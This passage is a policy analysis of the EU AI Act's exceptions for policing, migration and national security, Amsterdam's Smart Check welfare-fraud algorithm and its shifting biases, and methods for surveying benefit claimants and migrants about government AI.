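The official reasons for such exceptions are mainly security and urgency. The AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time, except in a few situations such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. *Recital 33* justifies these exceptions on the grounds that the public interest outweighs the risks. Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority, but *Recital 35* (Mishcon de Reya's copy) allows them to start without it when a case is too urgent to wait.

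Critics object that the exceptions leave people at the border with too little protection. Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) argues that the exceptions for migration will create gaps in accountability. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, warns in *Automating authority* that the EU is building the infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view and that this will reinforce existing discrimination.

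It is less clear that the rules are weaker because migrants can't vote. The secrecy depends on the activity, so a citizen whom the police suspect is told as little as an asylum seeker. Lawmakers worried about security might have written the same rules even if everyone affected could vote. Unlike the asylum seeker, though, the citizen can vote for a party that promises to change the rules.

One argument for secrecy is that people who know how a system works can deceive it. If applied consistently, this argument would also cover systems that look for false benefit claims, yet the Act puts welfare systems in the public part of the database. Missing a terrorist is much worse than paying a false claim, which may justify some of the difference, but this is a weaker reason for hiding the fact that an AI checks student visas.

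### Military and national security uses

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. This exclusion is in Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. The Omnibus amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion by the EU treaty's provision on national security and by the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

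In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's national security exclusion goes further than the EU's highest court allows. In 2020 the court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activities, but the Act also exempts private companies. Campaigners fear governments will stretch "national security" to cover border management.

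Vogiatzoglou thinks the exclusion may matter less in practice. A system that police also use for ordinary law enforcement must comply with the Act, and EU data protection law often applies even when the Act doesn't. But AI that processes only the data of people outside the EU can fall outside both. Human rights treaties still bind the governments that use it, though a foreigner may find it hard to enforce those treaties from abroad.

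### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, among others, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights, and the Omnibus provides for a questionnaire to simplify this. The amended paragraphs do not require anyone to ask welfare claimants what they think, even though the Act covers them. Amsterdam did ask claimants before it tested an AI on welfare applications.

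The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to use AI to select welfare applications for investigation, drawing on reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers in Amsterdam choose which applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can then demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the initial selection, hoping it would flag fewer people and more of the right ones.

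Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode to avoid discrimination. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the system labelled applications "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the label. Smart Check therefore had authority over who might be investigated, but not over who received benefits.

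The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups equally often, and measured this for both the caseworkers and the AI.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version of Smart Check (May 2022) | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected version, before the pilot | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
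| Corrected version, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The city corrected this by changing the weight given to past cases, but a different bias appeared when the system processed real applications. The journalists also found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

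The Max Planck Society says instead that Smart Check disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and that the city suspended it in 2025. The journalists' investigation is more reliable here because they had access to the system and data on its results. The bias against non-Dutch applicants appeared before the pilot, and the city ended the project in 2023.

### What benefit recipients told the city

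Amsterdam's Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and people who represent them. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Their comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to stop using age.

But the council opposed the whole project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It thought the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

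To see why that number matters, suppose a system catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent, and the system would flag 24 of those and 97 honest ones, so four out of five people it flagged would be honest. But Smart Check was also looking for serious mistakes, which may be much more common than fraud, so the council's figure probably made Smart Check look less useful than it could have been.

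The city went ahead anyway and, from April to July 2023, ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The system flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November, after the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who also have biases.

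Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) rightly credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the design and use of the system, but its main advice was to stop, and it had no power to make the city follow that advice. The elected city council also had little influence, since officials informed it only in the month when they had planned to start the pilot.

A general survey would probably have missed much of what the recipients said. Van der Vliet thought the caseworkers discriminated too, but a scale from "definitely a public servant" to "definitely the AI" might not show this, because someone who distrusts both might choose the midpoint, as might someone who is happy with either. Recipients could also question whether the city was solving the right problem. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more worried about rising living costs, having to report every change in their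 circumstances, and officials who distrusted them.

Fifteen people can't show how common these opinions are among Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 recipients. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check, because he thought there was too much emotion about the benefits system. The council was right that the system might discriminate, but only a test on real applications showed against whom. Officials can use a consultation to decide which harms to look for, then check error rates to see whether those harms occur.

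### Which safeguards people want

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Amit Haim and Dvir Yogev studied which safeguards make government algorithms more acceptable. In their conjoint experiment, 1,213 US adults each rated whether five proposals were acceptable, fair and efficient. The proposals varied at random in nine features, including the policy area, the system's accuracy and how the government would supervise it.

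Explaining the decision, giving people notice, offering them a hearing and involving a human each made proposals more acceptable. These safeguards all treat the person as an individual who can respond, which may be why they did better than the right of appeal offered to British claimants. Accuracy most affected how efficient people thought a system was, while the policy area most affected how fair and acceptable they found it.

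These results support giving claimants safeguards as well as an accurate system. But every proposal involved an algorithm, so people might want the same safeguards when a caseworker decides. Haim and Yogev also focused on the average effect of each feature, which can hide differences between the groups being decided about. Hearings could look popular overall even if people wanted them for benefit claimants but not for criminal suspects. Repeating the experiment with real claimants, and reporting the results for each safeguard by policy area, would show whether the public's priorities match those of the people affected.

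### Designing a better consultation

A welfare office that wants to know what claimants think must survey enough of them. It can *oversample* claimants, which means recruiting enough that they make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. Dong and colleagues did this in Britain but not in the US.

The table shows the benefit for a survey of 1,000 people, assuming that ratings vary as much as they did in the British study, each person gives one rating, and the office samples each group at random.

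| Claimants in the sample | Margin of error for claimants' average | Margin of error for the gap with non-claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | ±12.6 points | ±12.7 points |
| 200 | ±4.0 points | ±4.4 points |
| 500 | ±2.5 points | ±3.6 points |

The office could easily miss a gap of 5.9 points, like the one in the US, if it surveyed only 20 claimants, and would have a much better chance of finding it with 500. To report a national average, it would then have to weight the answers to correct for oversampling claimants. If claimants are half of the sample but a fifth of the population, each claimant's answer should count 0.4 times and everyone else's 1.6 times.

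Oversampling reduces random error, but it doesn't make the sample more typical of claimants. If the office recruits 500 claimants from an online panel, the sample will still leave out people who don't have internet access or don't speak the survey's language.

The office should also publish claimants' answers separately. Both surveys by Dong and colleagues found a gap that a single average would have hidden. Separating successful from unsuccessful claimants would also help, since a refusal can change how fair an AI seems.

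The office can divide its results only so finely. Splitting 500 claimants by gender, migration background and whether they had been refused would create eight groups of about 62, each with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. But broader groups can hide problems. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that equal error rates for migrants and non-migrants would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women. Interviews can help with groups too small for reliable averages, as long as nobody uses a few interviews to estimate how common a view is.

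A third method is to ask people to answer as if their positions were reversed. A taxpayer says what she would want if she were claiming benefits, and a claimant says what she would want for somebody else. Both should judge a caseworker as well as the AI, so that the office can calculate the self-other gap. Within each group, a randomly chosen half should answer from their own position and the other half from the reversed one, so that people can't repeat their first answer just to seem consistent.

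The office could also ask taxpayers to predict what claimants want, but should keep this as a separate question. Wrong predictions, like those of the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys, can show what officials are likely to misjudge. But neither these predictions nor asking taxpayers to imagine making a claim can replace asking claimants.

These methods can reveal disagreements, but nobody seems to have tested whether they lead an office to choose a better system. Amsterdam's experience suggests that the timing of the consultation also matters. Officials had worked on Smart Check for about two years before they consulted the Participation Council, and by then stopping had become harder to consider than changing the list of variables.

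### Non-citizens and future claimants

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from welfare claimants in two rich countries, and the methods would be much harder to use with migrants. Visa applicants live abroad, future asylum seekers haven't arrived, and many of those refused have left, so a survey of citizens can't oversample any of these groups.

People the authorities can find may not feel free to say what they think. The European Commission describes people in the migration system as often vulnerable and dependent on what the authorities do. If an asylum office asks applicants about its AI while they are waiting for a decision, they have an obvious reason to praise it. An independent organisation could run the survey and keep the answers anonymous, but applicants would still have to trust it to do so.

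People who already have a residence permit may speak more freely, but the system worked for them. Lawyers and advice groups could help find people whose applications failed. That would still leave out people who never got advice, who may have had the most trouble with the system.

Future benefit claimants are also hard to reach, because many don't yet know they will claim. Smart Check was meant to screen new applications, but the benefit recipients on the Participation Council were already in the system. Asking people who expect to claim soon may not help much, since in Britain they were no better than other non-claimants at predicting what claimants wanted. Researchers could instead follow a large group for several years and repeat the questions after some members had started claiming.

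The Max Planck Society reports that the researchers are now working with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to reach vulnerable people in Denmark. Official records might help them find new claimants whom an online panel would miss. Those records would be much less useful for finding visa applicants abroad. These applicants also can't check the EU's public database to see whether an AI will help assess them.
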